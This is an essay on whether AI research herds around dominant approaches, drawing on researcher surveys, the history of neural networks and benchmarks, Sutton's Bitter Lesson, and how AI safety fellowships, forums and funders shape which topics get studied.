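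Even a perfect measure of concentration would not show its cause, since researchers may choose the same topic because they believe in it or because working on it is rewarded. Published papers have also passed review, so they may reflect what reviewers like more than what researchers tried. arXiv avoids some of this filtering, but an author who hopes to get a paper into a conference will still choose a topic with reviewers in mind.

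Tracking the counts over time doesn't reveal whether researchers adopted a method because of the evidence for it or the rewards for using it, since the two tend to arrive together. AlexNet gave researchers good reason to believe in deep learning and also made it a good way to earn citations. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed the careers of more than 5,000 researchers active at leading machine learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet. After 2012, those who stayed closer to their earlier work published more papers, but their work had less citation impact. Previously successful researchers were slower to change direction.

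Researchers who wanted only to publish as many papers as possible therefore had a reason to stay in their existing area. Wanting citations was a reason to switch to deep learning, and so was being persuaded by AlexNet's results. A researcher's list of publications would be the same whether they switched in 2014 for either of these reasons or both.

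## Do AI researchers believe in the direction their field has taken?

Several teams have surveyed researchers about their field's direction. In a 2022 survey of natural language processing (NLP) researchers, most respondents thought their field put too much effort into making models bigger. In a broader survey three years later, most respondents doubted that scaling would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Meanwhile, the field has moved further toward scaling. Whether this is herding depends on what researchers meant by their complaints.

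### What researchers think, and what they think others think

Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in May and June 2022. They asked respondents whether they agreed with each of a series of statements about the field, and what percentage of their colleagues would agree. For the percentage, respondents picked a range, such as 40–60%, and the average guess uses the midpoint of each range.

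Michael and colleagues recruited people through the mailing list of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body, as well as through Twitter, conference flyers and personal emails to senior authors. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, they analysed the 327 who had written at least two papers for ACL venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who met that condition. In this group, 73% worked or studied at universities and 22% worked for companies. About 58% of respondents came from the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members.

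| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up versions of existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| Researchers should give more priority to insights from other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
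| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

The 30-point error about scaling was the largest in the survey. Some of it may arise because people with no idea what their colleagues think will probably guess about 50%, which pulls the average guess towards the middle whenever opinion is lopsided. Michael and colleagues raise this possibility, and it could explain much of the error in the table.

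Half of respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar, and about half thought that some would require strong assumptions designed by experts. Respondents' average guesses of these shares were both at least 12 points too low, which put them further from 50% than the true figures. A tendency to guess near 50% can't explain these errors. Respondents do seem to have overestimated the field's belief in scale.

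People who answer a survey about controversies may also be unusually critical, in which case their guesses could describe the whole field better than their own answers do. But for 47% of all eligible authors to believe in scaling, about 49% of those who didn't take part would have to believe in it, nearly three times the share among those who did. The skew towards academics doesn't explain the whole gap either. Company researchers were less keen on insights from other disciplines than academics were, but 68% of them still wanted to give these insights more priority, well above the average guess of 53%.

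### How misjudging colleagues could sustain herding

*Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most of them think. It can easily arise when people see what others do but not what they believe. A researcher who reads hundreds of papers on bigger models may infer that their authors have faith in bigger models, when many of them have private doubts. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics may be less willing to speak in public, and that social media amplify already prominent voices.

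Suppose Ben, the researcher who works on logical rules, has an idea for adding grammar rules to a language model. He expects reviewers to reject the paper if at least two of the three believe that scaling will solve everything. The chance of drawing at least two such reviewers is 46% if 47% of all reviewers believe this, and 8% if only 17% do. If Ben thinks the share is 47% when it is 17%, he might reasonably drop the idea because he thinks the risk is six times as high as it is. If he writes a paper about a bigger model instead, the next student will take it as further evidence that everyone believes in scaling.

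Ben still trusts his own judgment, unlike someone in an information cascade, but he expects others to disagree. Telling everyone the true figures could therefore be enough to change his mind about submitting the paper. It would help less if reviewers held the same mistaken belief and rejected work they liked because they thought nobody else would care.

The survey only partly fits this explanation. The average respondent guessed that most colleagues saw too much focus on scale and benchmarks, and people who expect a majority to agree with them are not keeping quiet because they feel alone. For benchmarks, reward is a simpler explanation, because a researcher may wish the field cared less about scores but still need a good score to get the next paper accepted.

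Pluralistic ignorance is more plausible for work that draws on other disciplines. Support for such work was above 80%, but only 11% of respondents guessed it would be that high. Michael and colleagues offer another explanation, that the support is partly wishful thinking. Many researchers may like the idea of using linguistics or cognitive science without knowing how to get useful results from them. Correcting their beliefs about their colleagues wouldn't solve that problem.

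It is hard to tell whether learning the survey's results led researchers to change topics, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, only months after the survey closed. ChatGPT changed the evidence about language models and the rewards for studying them at the same time.

### Doubts about the route to general AI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI 2025). It received 475 responses, 67% from people based mainly in academia and 19% from corporate researchers. The best-known result is that 76% thought scaling up existing AI systems was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reports that Stuart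 Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the AAAI report, criticised the vast investment in scaling as misplaced.

The 76% is probably not a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems with physical bodies). If a similar share chose AGI, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 260 people who were interested enough in the subject to select it.

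AAAI also asked what share of a system's techniques would need to be symbolic, such as formal logic, for it to reach human-level reasoning. Of the respondents, 61.8% said at least half, but only 24.8% said three-quarters or more. The 37% in between answered around the middle of the scale, where people without a firm opinion often end up.

In another result, respondents came closer to directly accusing their field of herding. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter of the same report, 74% of those who answered said that hype drives the directions of AI research. Only 36% of the survey's respondents took this set of questions, and the chapter warns about their self-selection. The question was also leading, since it asked how the mismatch between perception and reality was hindering research, which presumed that it was.

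*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen et al., 2025) surveyed 303 researchers from fields including NLP, machine learning and neuroscience between November 2024 and January 2025. About 71% did not consider current systems based on language models intelligent, and about 60% doubted that future systems using similar technology would be. About 77% of senior researchers denied that current systems are intelligent, but 56% of students said they are, so a sample with more students would have been less sceptical.

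Scepticism about whether current AI systems are intelligent is weak evidence of herding, because only 16.2% of respondents said that creating intelligent technology was one of their research goals, while 58.1% wanted to create useful technology. A researcher can believe a language model is the best tool for translating documents and still deny that it is intelligent. Respondents who wanted to build intelligent systems were more likely to consider current ones intelligent. They may have chosen their work because of that belief, or come to believe it through the work.

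Højer and colleagues also see signs that researchers have become more inclined to think models can understand. In 2022, respondents to the Metasurvey split evenly over whether a text-only model could understand language. In the later survey, only about a third listed understanding as something current systems lack. The comparison is shaky, though, because some respondents evidently left items unticked without believing that systems had them. For example, 47% didn't list a physical body, which ChatGPT certainly lacks.

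### What researchers say about their own choices

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) spent November 2022 to May 2023 interviewing 26 NLP researchers, who described a cycle. After an important paper, many researchers rush to apply its method to every available task. Gururaja and colleagues call this the *exploit* phase. Once the easy results run out, people turn to the method's flaws and to new ideas. This *explore* phase eventually produces the next important paper.

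Most interviewees had a low opinion of exploit work, even though it had served them well. One joked that they could find their own by sorting their publications by citation count. Some had done such work early in their careers as a hedge against riskier projects. A mid-career researcher no longer wanted to "just push numbers" and was happy to leave that to graduate students. These remarks suggest that rewards keep some junior researchers working on the leading approach, but they are too few to show how common this is. The interviewees also saw value in the first rush of papers on a method, which shows where the method works and which obvious ideas fail.

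One interviewee said that anyone who tries to break the paradigm will get bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days". More interviewees worried that the field's growth had left peer review to inexperienced people. They also described a constraint that Gururaja and colleagues call a "software lottery", by analogy with Hooker's hardware lottery. Shared software lets a new student get started in a few weeks instead of about six months, but only with methods the software supports. By 2021, 46.7% of papers in the ACL's archive cited BERT, an early language model from Google. Not all of them used it, but no other paper had come close to that share in a single year.

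Few interviewees valued scaling highly as a research contribution, though many said that others did, much as in the Metasurvey. Some defended scaling, arguing that larger models had shown unexpected abilities, which made scaling a form of exploration, and that critics underestimated the engineering involved. Benchmarks also had defenders, who credited them with moving the field away from elegant techniques that performed poorly.

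Gururaja and colleagues interviewed only people with at least three publications, so they missed anyone who had given up early. One interviewee did mention linguists who left NLP because the focus on machine learning had alienated them, and surveys of the field's current members miss people who left for such reasons.

A few prominent insiders have made similar complaints in public. Llion Jones, one of the eight people who invented the Transformer, told an audience in October 2025 that he was "absolutely sick" of it. According to VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers*, he argued that even researchers paid a million dollars a year may feel pressure to prove their worth with low-risk projects. He wants the field to do more exploratory research. Jones has an interest in this argument because his company, Sakana AI, recruits staff by offering them research freedom.

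Jones still thinks the Transformer works. MUFG, a Japanese financial group, quotes him as saying that research on it can still produce "enormous value", and he points to major advances in AI systems that write software. He worries that too few people are looking for a breakthrough that would reach the same goal more efficiently. In terms of Kitcher's model, he believes method A is good but the next researcher would be more useful working on method B.

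### Does discontent mean herding?

Complaining about a field is much easier than changing one's own work. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) gives an example from software engineering, a neighbouring area of computer science. When asked what threatened the field's future, 31.2% of respondents brought up AI without prompting, and some complained that it was crowding out other research. Only 7.0% mentioned AI when asked what the community should change, though respondents may have considered other reforms more urgent.

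Jones, by contrast, is working on a replacement for the Transformer, and LeCun left Meta to pursue world models. Their actions are better evidence of conviction than anonymous survey answers, but they are little guide to what less famous researchers would do if all research directions were rewarded equally.

Some complaints may reflect the position of the person making them. In the Metasurvey, 82% of academics thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of company researchers. People who held this view were also more likely to think the field focused too much on scale (correlation 0.43). Academics who can't afford to train large models have good reason to notice the drawbacks of that focus, but they also have a reason to wish the field valued something else.

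Researchers can also find a method unsatisfying and still choose it because it works. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI. Since 72% saw too much focus on scale, at least about 29% must have held both opinions. Researchers who doubt that the leading approach will reach AGI also may not know what to do instead. Jensen and colleagues point out that the successor to a dominant paradigm is often obvious only in retrospect. Someone who gives language models a 20% chance of leading to AGI, and every known alternative 5%, would answer AAAI's question with "unlikely" and still work on language models out of conviction.

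Expert opinion about research directions has a poor record. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts chose any number of approaches that might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Cognitive science came first at 47.9%, ahead of neural networks (39.6%), faster hardware (37.3%) and large datasets (35.5%), the combination behind today's leading systems.

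Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how the question is phrased. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…* reports that researchers saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but did not expect the same chance for every occupation until 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap is hard to justify.

Language models have since done much that the sceptical majority doubted, including difficult reasoning and large software projects. This doesn't refute every sceptical answer. The 2022 statement about scaling referred to "established existing techniques", and developers have since added new training methods as well as more computing power. Some systems also use symbolic tools, such as calculators and proof checkers, which slightly supports those who expected a mixture. But the half of respondents who thought some important language problems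 would require explicit linguistic structure now look mistaken about most of the problems they could have meant.

The models' success doesn't rule out herding either, since researchers who followed others against their own beliefs may still have chosen the right direction. Neither Michael and colleagues nor Højer and colleagues asked what respondents would work on if every approach offered the same credit, money and equipment. Their surveys show a gap between what many researchers said they wanted from the field and what the field went on to do, but not how many of those researchers would have worked on something else, or whether the field would have made more progress if they had.

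## What do earlier changes of paradigm in AI show?

AI's history offers some evidence on whether neglected approaches are worth continuing to research, because the field has changed its leading approach more than once and eventually adopted one it had neglected. Neural networks attracted great interest around 1960, almost disappeared from AI in the 1970s, revived in the late 1980s, fell out of fashion again in the 1990s, and became dominant after 2012.

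### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

In July 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Office of Naval Research, which funded his work, announced an early neural network called the *perceptron*. After training on 30 or 40 squares, it could classify a new one as being on the left or the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected such machines to walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence.

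These claims annoyed many supporters of *symbolic AI*, the approach in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols, as Ben's does. One of them was Marvin Minsky of MIT, who had been at school with Rosenblatt. In 1969, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what these networks could and couldn't do.

The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the total is greater than a threshold. If it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, no choice of weights and threshold will make it switch on when exactly one input is 1 and stay off otherwise. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The perceptron must stay off when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so it also switches on when both inputs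 are 1.

A middle layer solves the problem. One unit in it turns on when at least one input is on, another turns on when both are, and the output turns on only when the first unit is on and the second is off. Researchers in the 1960s knew that extra layers would help, but they had no good way to train them.

Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* and found that most of the damage to the field came before Minsky and Papert published the book of proofs usually blamed for killing it. A group at Stanford University had already moved to other engineering problems. Another, at the Stanford Research Institute, ran out of money for its network in 1966 and switched to a robot that used symbolic methods. Rosenblatt carried on, but he had failed to find money for a larger machine well before the book appeared.

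The Office of Naval Research typically gave grants of $40,000 or $50,000. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (later renamed DARPA), had chosen symbolic AI and gave much larger sums. According to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM, ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford, and awarded the money without formal competitions. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) quotes Edward Feigenbaum, a leading symbolic researcher, who recalled that students of a few pioneers were "in" and that the grant holders helped ARPA plan its next projects.

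Minsky and Papert wrote the book partly because they were competing for this money. Papert later wrote that they had thought funding and effort were being wasted on neural networks. But the funders' doubts seem to have been sincere. Marshall Yovits, who had handled Rosenblatt's grants at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time. Pressure from Congress for research with direct military uses also hurt Rosenblatt, who offered few applications.

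The proofs in Minsky and Papert's book were about networks with a single trainable layer. They offered only an "intuitive judgement" that networks with more layers would be disappointing. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that enthusiasts had never regarded the single-layer machine as typical. Most AI researchers still took the book as a verdict on neural networks as a whole. In a later article, Olazaran argues that this "official history" owed much to the success of symbolic AI, which by then had the money and the authority.

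The official history then helped to justify the dominance of symbolic AI. In 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of its founders, cited the lack of a serious competing theory as evidence for their own. This was weak evidence, because hardly anyone had the money to develop a competitor. AI had plenty of researchers, and membership of its main US special interest group almost tripled, from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. But those who still worked on neural networks were mostly in neuroscience and psychology, and many were in Europe.

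Neural network research revived after 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised *backpropagation*. This method starts from the error in a network's output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed. It could train the middle layers, which Rosenblatt's generation had been unable to do. The number of neural network researchers rose from about 200 in 1986 to 1,200 in 1988, according to one count that Olazaran cites.

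Minsky and Papert then changed how they described their book. In 1981, Minsky had said that it put a stop to thousands of papers on perceptrons. In 1988, Papert complained that AI researchers had "appropriated" it as proof that neural networks were universally bad. His essay *One AI or Many?* compares the standard history to a fairy tale in which he is given a part.

Many researchers joined the neural network revival before the large grants arrived. In a 1990 survey of 700 researchers in the field, 310 had entered it in 1986 or 1987. DARPA announced its programme in 1988, and the $33 million it approved was for projects due to start in 1989. The timing suggests that the new results attracted more of these newcomers than DARPA's grants did, though some may have expected money to follow.

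Olazaran probably underrates technical causes. He starts from the principle that the outcome of a controversy decides which side is technically superior, so technical superiority can't explain the outcome. But Rosenblatt's contemporaries couldn't train a middle layer, and interest surged once people could. Funding and rivalry better explain why so few people in AI kept looking for a solution in the meantime.

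### The turn to benchmarks

Symbolic AI had its own crisis in the late 1980s. Companies had invested heavily in *expert systems*, which draw conclusions from facts and if-then rules that specialists write by hand. The rules failed in situations the specialists hadn't foreseen. One medical program diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because none of its rules excluded that diagnosis for men. Investors and funders withdrew, and the rival schools of AI still had no agreed way to decide which of them was right.

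DARPA had begun trying a different way of awarding money. In 1985, Allen Sears, one of its managers, proposed a contest in speech recognition. Teams would run their programs on recordings they had not heard, and the program that transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant. All the teams would have to share their methods. Liberman's *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* calls this arrangement a "common task", with shared training data and a formal measure of success.

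Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. A team from Carnegie Mellon entered a system of hand-written rules. The company BBN entered a *hidden Markov model*, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states, such as parts of sounds. The model learns from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and what signal each tends to produce, then finds the most probable words. BBN won narrowly, and its approach won clearly in 1988, when five more teams competed.

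Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, but scorn and technical limits had held them back. John Makhoul, who helped to build BBN's models, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". Earlier computers had also been too slow, and digital recordings too scarce, to train them well. A contest judged only on accuracy removed the obstacle of linguists' scorn.

Not all researchers welcomed the contests, and one compared them to being in first grade again. But DARPA had money when little other funding was available. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, say that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. A change in rewards therefore got researchers to take part, and the results gave them a reason to change their minds.

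Publication changed more slowly. In 1993, Kenneth Church and others started a small workshop for statistical work on language, because they wanted a "seat at the table" in a field that had little space for it. The workshop grew into EMNLP, now one of the field's main conferences. Sections evaluating results were rare in language-processing papers in the early 1990s but standard a decade later. Church later worried that the movement had been too successful and had left little room for anything else.

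### The years out of fashion

Statistical methods didn't immediately lead to a monoculture. According to Koch and Peterson, several families of methods competed in the 1990s and 2000s, and each was popular for a time. Decision trees were easy to explain. *Support vector machines*, which separate two categories by the widest possible margin, had mathematical guarantees. On the small datasets of the time, the main methods were about equally accurate.

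Neural networks were one of these families, but they became less popular. Training could get stuck on a poor solution, so researchers had to adjust the network's settings by trial and error and start again. Training was also slow on ordinary processors, and special chips cost too much. So even a researcher with no career worries could reasonably have preferred a support vector machine.

Some reviewers seem to have gone further and dismissed the whole subject. Hinton recalled that a conference rejected one of his papers because it had already accepted another on deep learning. In 2012, a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper from Yann LeCun's group on labelling the objects in a scene, although it reported record accuracy on standard datasets. LeCun protested in a letter to the organisers that the reviewers had dismissed the work without understanding it. ICML accepted the paper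 the same year. Both accounts come from researchers whose papers were rejected, and researchers of every kind complain about reviewers. But the reviewers rejected LeCun's paper despite its record accuracy, so they probably objected in part to the method itself.

Hinton in Toronto, LeCun in New York and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal carried on, as did Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland. From 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation with government and private funding, supported a programme led by Hinton that included LeCun and Bengio. The programme cost only a few hundred thousand dollars a year, much of it spent on bringing its scattered members together. When NeurIPS rejected the group's proposal for a deep learning workshop in 2007, the group held its own meeting nearby with CIFAR's support.

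In 2006, Hinton and two colleagues published a way to prepare a deep network for training by building it up one layer at a time. The method renewed interest in networks with many layers, though later researchers mostly found they didn't need it. CIFAR didn't require quick practical applications or benchmark wins, so its support resembled the grants Azoulay and colleagues studied in medicine, which gave researchers time to produce results.

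By then Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were established professors, which fits the idea that career pressure was keeping others away from neural networks. Their students took a larger career risk by working on them.

CIFAR's contribution is easy to exaggerate. Banks were already using LeCun's networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s. In the late 2000s, Andrew Ng and students at Stanford showed that graphics processors greatly sped up training, and other groups were building the large image collections that deep networks needed. Without CIFAR, deep learning might have arrived a few years later, perhaps from other people.

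### AlexNet and the spread of deep learning

In 2012, Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in the annual contest on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Each program could make five guesses per picture. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for about 15% of pictures, compared with 26% for the best rival.

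AlexNet's design was close to that of a network LeCun had built in 1989. According to Koch and Peterson, the main change was size. LeCun's network had about 10,000 parameters and AlexNet had 60 million, which graphics processors had made practical. The other families of methods couldn't benefit as much from faster chips or bigger datasets.

Google and Facebook soon hired the leaders of the once-unfashionable groups, and control of research funding moved from government to companies. In 2022, the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion.

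Koch and Peterson give the fullest account of how deep learning then displaced its rivals. They interviewed 45 people, including DARPA managers, inventors of statistical methods, company researchers and critics of deep learning, and used archives for the early decades because many of the founders had died. They also searched about 90,000 papers published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords linked to five approaches. They used a statistical model to estimate how many papers on each approach appeared over time and when the rate changed significantly.

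The rate for neural networks rose sharply in 2013. The rates for the other approaches hardly changed, so their share of a fast-growing field shrank. This is what one would see if nearly all of the field's growth went into deep learning. If many people had abandoned the other methods, papers on them should have become rarer, unless newcomers took their place. Koch and Peterson's claim that deep learning grew at the expense of other research is therefore stronger than their counts support.

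Koch and Peterson attribute the concentration partly to benchmarks, which make a small improvement on the current record the safest plan for a paper. They also attribute it to the companies, for whom more data and computing power were a more predictable investment than a new idea. A scientist at Apple told them that a larger model might bring smaller and smaller improvements, but "at least you are guaranteed". Researchers also stopped reporting some strengths other than accuracy. Papers in the 1990s often graphed accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learned from little data, but tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these graphs.

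Koch and Peterson conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because outside funders set its problems and a single measure of success. The decades of freedom before that had produced rival schools that could neither refute nor learn from one another. But they say the same narrow measure discouraged researchers from exploring methods that were easier to explain or needed less data and electricity. They think nobody can say whether a monoculture is better or worse overall.

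The later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large networks excelled at it. Because it was hard to explain how these networks worked, reviewers had less to judge apart from the score, so they relied on benchmarks even more.

This account explains the years after 2012 better than it explains the takeover itself. In 1987 and 2012, a contest with a single score let an unfashionable method publicly beat the leading one. Reviewers, who weighed several qualities at once, had been less welcoming to these methods.

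Benchmarks may now offer outsiders less help. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) finds that little attention is paid to whether many of the benchmarks highlighted for today's models measure what they are supposed to, and argues that these benchmarks function more as marketing than as standardised measurement. Outsiders have less chance of beating a company that chooses which scores to publicise than they had when DARPA chose the test and kept the recordings secret from the competitors.

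### The case for concentration

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* makes the best-known argument for backing methods that scale. Sutton wrote that researchers repeatedly try to build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then slows. Meanwhile, computing power becomes cheaper, and the general methods that can use more of it, search (examining many possibilities) and learning from data, eventually perform far better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

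If Sutton is right, much of the variety a field loses by concentrating has little value, because it consists of clever shortcuts that bigger computers will soon make obsolete. Concentration also has advantages. Church and Hestness note that general-purpose computers have tended to beat specialised ones because a larger market pays for faster improvement. When thousands of researchers use the same kind of network, one better chip or piece of software helps them all. A divided field might also never have paid for the largest models.

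By 2021, the deep learning system AlphaFold had largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape, which biologists had worked on for half a century. In July 2025, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. AI systems have since moved on to open questions in mathematics.

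Predictions that scaling was nearly exhausted have been inaccurate. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, told Koch and Peterson that returns in the field had been diminishing for years, and that training runs costing billions might produce models only 20% better. Models have improved far more than that, although some of the improvement came from new training methods.

These successes show that concentrating on deep learning paid off after 2012, but not that concentrating earlier would have worked, because the field would have chosen something else. In the early 1980s, the field favoured symbolic AI. Japan's government launched an $850 million computing project that emphasised it, and DARPA responded with a programme of about $1 billion. Deep learning was available to scale in 2012 because a minority had kept working on neural networks through two periods when most of the field considered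 the approach unpromising.

A funder in 1995 couldn't have used Sutton's lesson to choose which method to back. Hidden Markov models and support vector machines also learned from data, and both had better recent results than neural networks. Researchers discovered which method gained most from extra computing power only by trying them at a large scale. Sutton has since questioned whether language models are the right way to apply his lesson, because they learn by imitating human text instead of from their own experience.

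The arguments for concentrating on one approach and for preserving alternatives are therefore compatible. In 2004, neural network research needed only a few groups with secure jobs, modest grants and somewhere to meet, and later a public test that they could win. In the example based on Kitcher's model, nine researchers out of 100 were enough to preserve nearly half of method B's promise. After 2012, the field could put most of its effort into deep learning and still leave a similarly small share for other approaches.

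### The programmes that failed

The story of neural networks is weak evidence that funders should be generous to any stubborn minority. People tell this story because the minority won, and they rarely write histories of approaches that a few researchers defended for decades without success.

In the late 1960s, Rosenblatt also tried to transfer memories between rats by injecting untrained rats with extracts from the brains of trained ones. Some early experiments by other researchers had seemed promising, but his later work suggested that any effect was very small at most, and the field faded away. In 1968, neither this project nor his work on perceptrons was fashionable or had produced convincing results, so an observer could not easily have known which would prove important.

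Funders see many more such cases than historians do. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research for decades, told Olazaran that most programmes make, within a few years, 80 or 90% of the progress they will ever make. He had lost count of the researchers who said they would have succeeded with one more year or another million dollars. Rosenblatt's supporters could have said the same, but one more year would not have been enough, since backpropagation didn't become popular until 15 years after his death in 1971.

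The value of supporting minority approaches depends on how many of them fail, and there is no good record of that. Suppose a funder gives each neglected approach $500,000 a year for 20 years, or $10 million in all. Each success then costs $200 million if one approach in 20 succeeds, or $10 billion if one in 1,000 does. The higher figure is only half of what Google, Microsoft and Meta spent on AI research in 2022. A success as large as deep learning could justify even that, but most successes are much smaller, and some would have happened without the funder's help. The calculation also leaves out the careers of the researchers who spend 20 years on approaches that fail.

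## Who decides what AI safety research gets done?

CIFAR kept Hinton's scattered group together for a few hundred thousand dollars a year. AI safety research now receives thousands of times as much, but one philanthropic funder supplies much of the money, and a few companies employ many of the researchers. The field's choice of topics could therefore depend on a few people's judgment.

Suppose Ana and Ben decide to move into AI safety. Ana wants to improve how language models learn from human feedback. Ben wants to use formal logic to prove that an AI system will stay within set limits.

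### Getting into the field

Many newcomers begin with a short fellowship. One of the best known is run by MATS (2026), a non-profit that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Its autumn 2026 programme lasted ten weeks. It paid fellows $5,000 a month, provided another $8,000 a month for computing power, and covered housing, meals and travel.

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS programme, and about 120 received offers. According to MATS, a language model screened out the weakest applications and then scored the rest against set criteria. For experimental research, research skills made up half of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. The top 600 or so applicants then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them.

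The formula also lowered applicants' research scores if their experience didn't match the projects they had applied for, multiplying the scores by 0.85 for experience in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 for experience in a distant one. If Ana and Ben both score 8 out of 10 on everything, but Ana's experience matches a project and Ben's is distant from all of them, her total is 8 and his is 6.4. Even a perfect research score would raise Ben's total only to 7.

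A ten-week programme has good reason to prefer people who can start work at once. MATS welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning experience, and Ben could avoid the penalty by finding a mentor who works on formal proofs. But if no mentor works on his topic, he is at a disadvantage even if everyone involved thinks the topic is promising. The next group of researchers will tend to resemble the current mentors, many of whom work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

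MATS reports that 75% of fellows who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. In a voluntary survey of past fellows, 32 said the programme had improved their skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Successful fellows were probably more likely to reply, but the answers suggest that a mentor's opinion still matters after the fellowship ends.

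Ana and Ben could also do PhDs. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that most academics considered alignment a fringe subject until recently, but that many students now pursue it. Universities offer more freedom than companies, but the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

### Forums as well as conferences

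Safety researchers publish at the same conferences as other AI researchers, but many also post their work on LessWrong, a web forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is too slow for research on the newest models. Discussion on the forums starts within hours and can be very detailed.

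Researchers can post on forums without the approval of conference reviewers, but forums give established members of the safety community more influence. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at conferences. One common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

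Conference reviewers and the forum's members have different tastes, though having two places to publish won't help Ben much if neither audience is interested in his work on logic. One count, which used a language model to sort papers by title and abstract, found 2,328 safety papers among those accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657. Only nine were about *control* (using a model safely even if it may be working against its developers), although control is popular on the forums.

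The same count shows that the safety community's influence is limited. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, but only about 16% of the 2026 safety papers had an identifiable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. The count could have missed some links, but most of the recent growth seems to come from researchers who don't depend on MATS or the field's usual donors.

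### A few funders

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving committed another $352 million in August 2026 and expected to pass $1 billion for the year. Fieldbuilding includes training programmes, so not all of this money pays for research.

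Other funders are much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, started its Alignment Project in 2025 with about £15 million for outside researchers. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes a training organisation that began making quick grants in 2026 and a fund that gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000.

Having one dominant funder is risky for unusual proposals. Suppose each funder has a one-in-five chance of liking Ben's idea. If he applies to five funders who judge independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 67%. If there is only one funder, or if all five think alike, the chance is 20%. Transformer describes the field's donors as a close circle with strong ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of these donors also know the researchers socially,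 which helps them share information but can also lead them to mistake a common opinion for a well-tested one.

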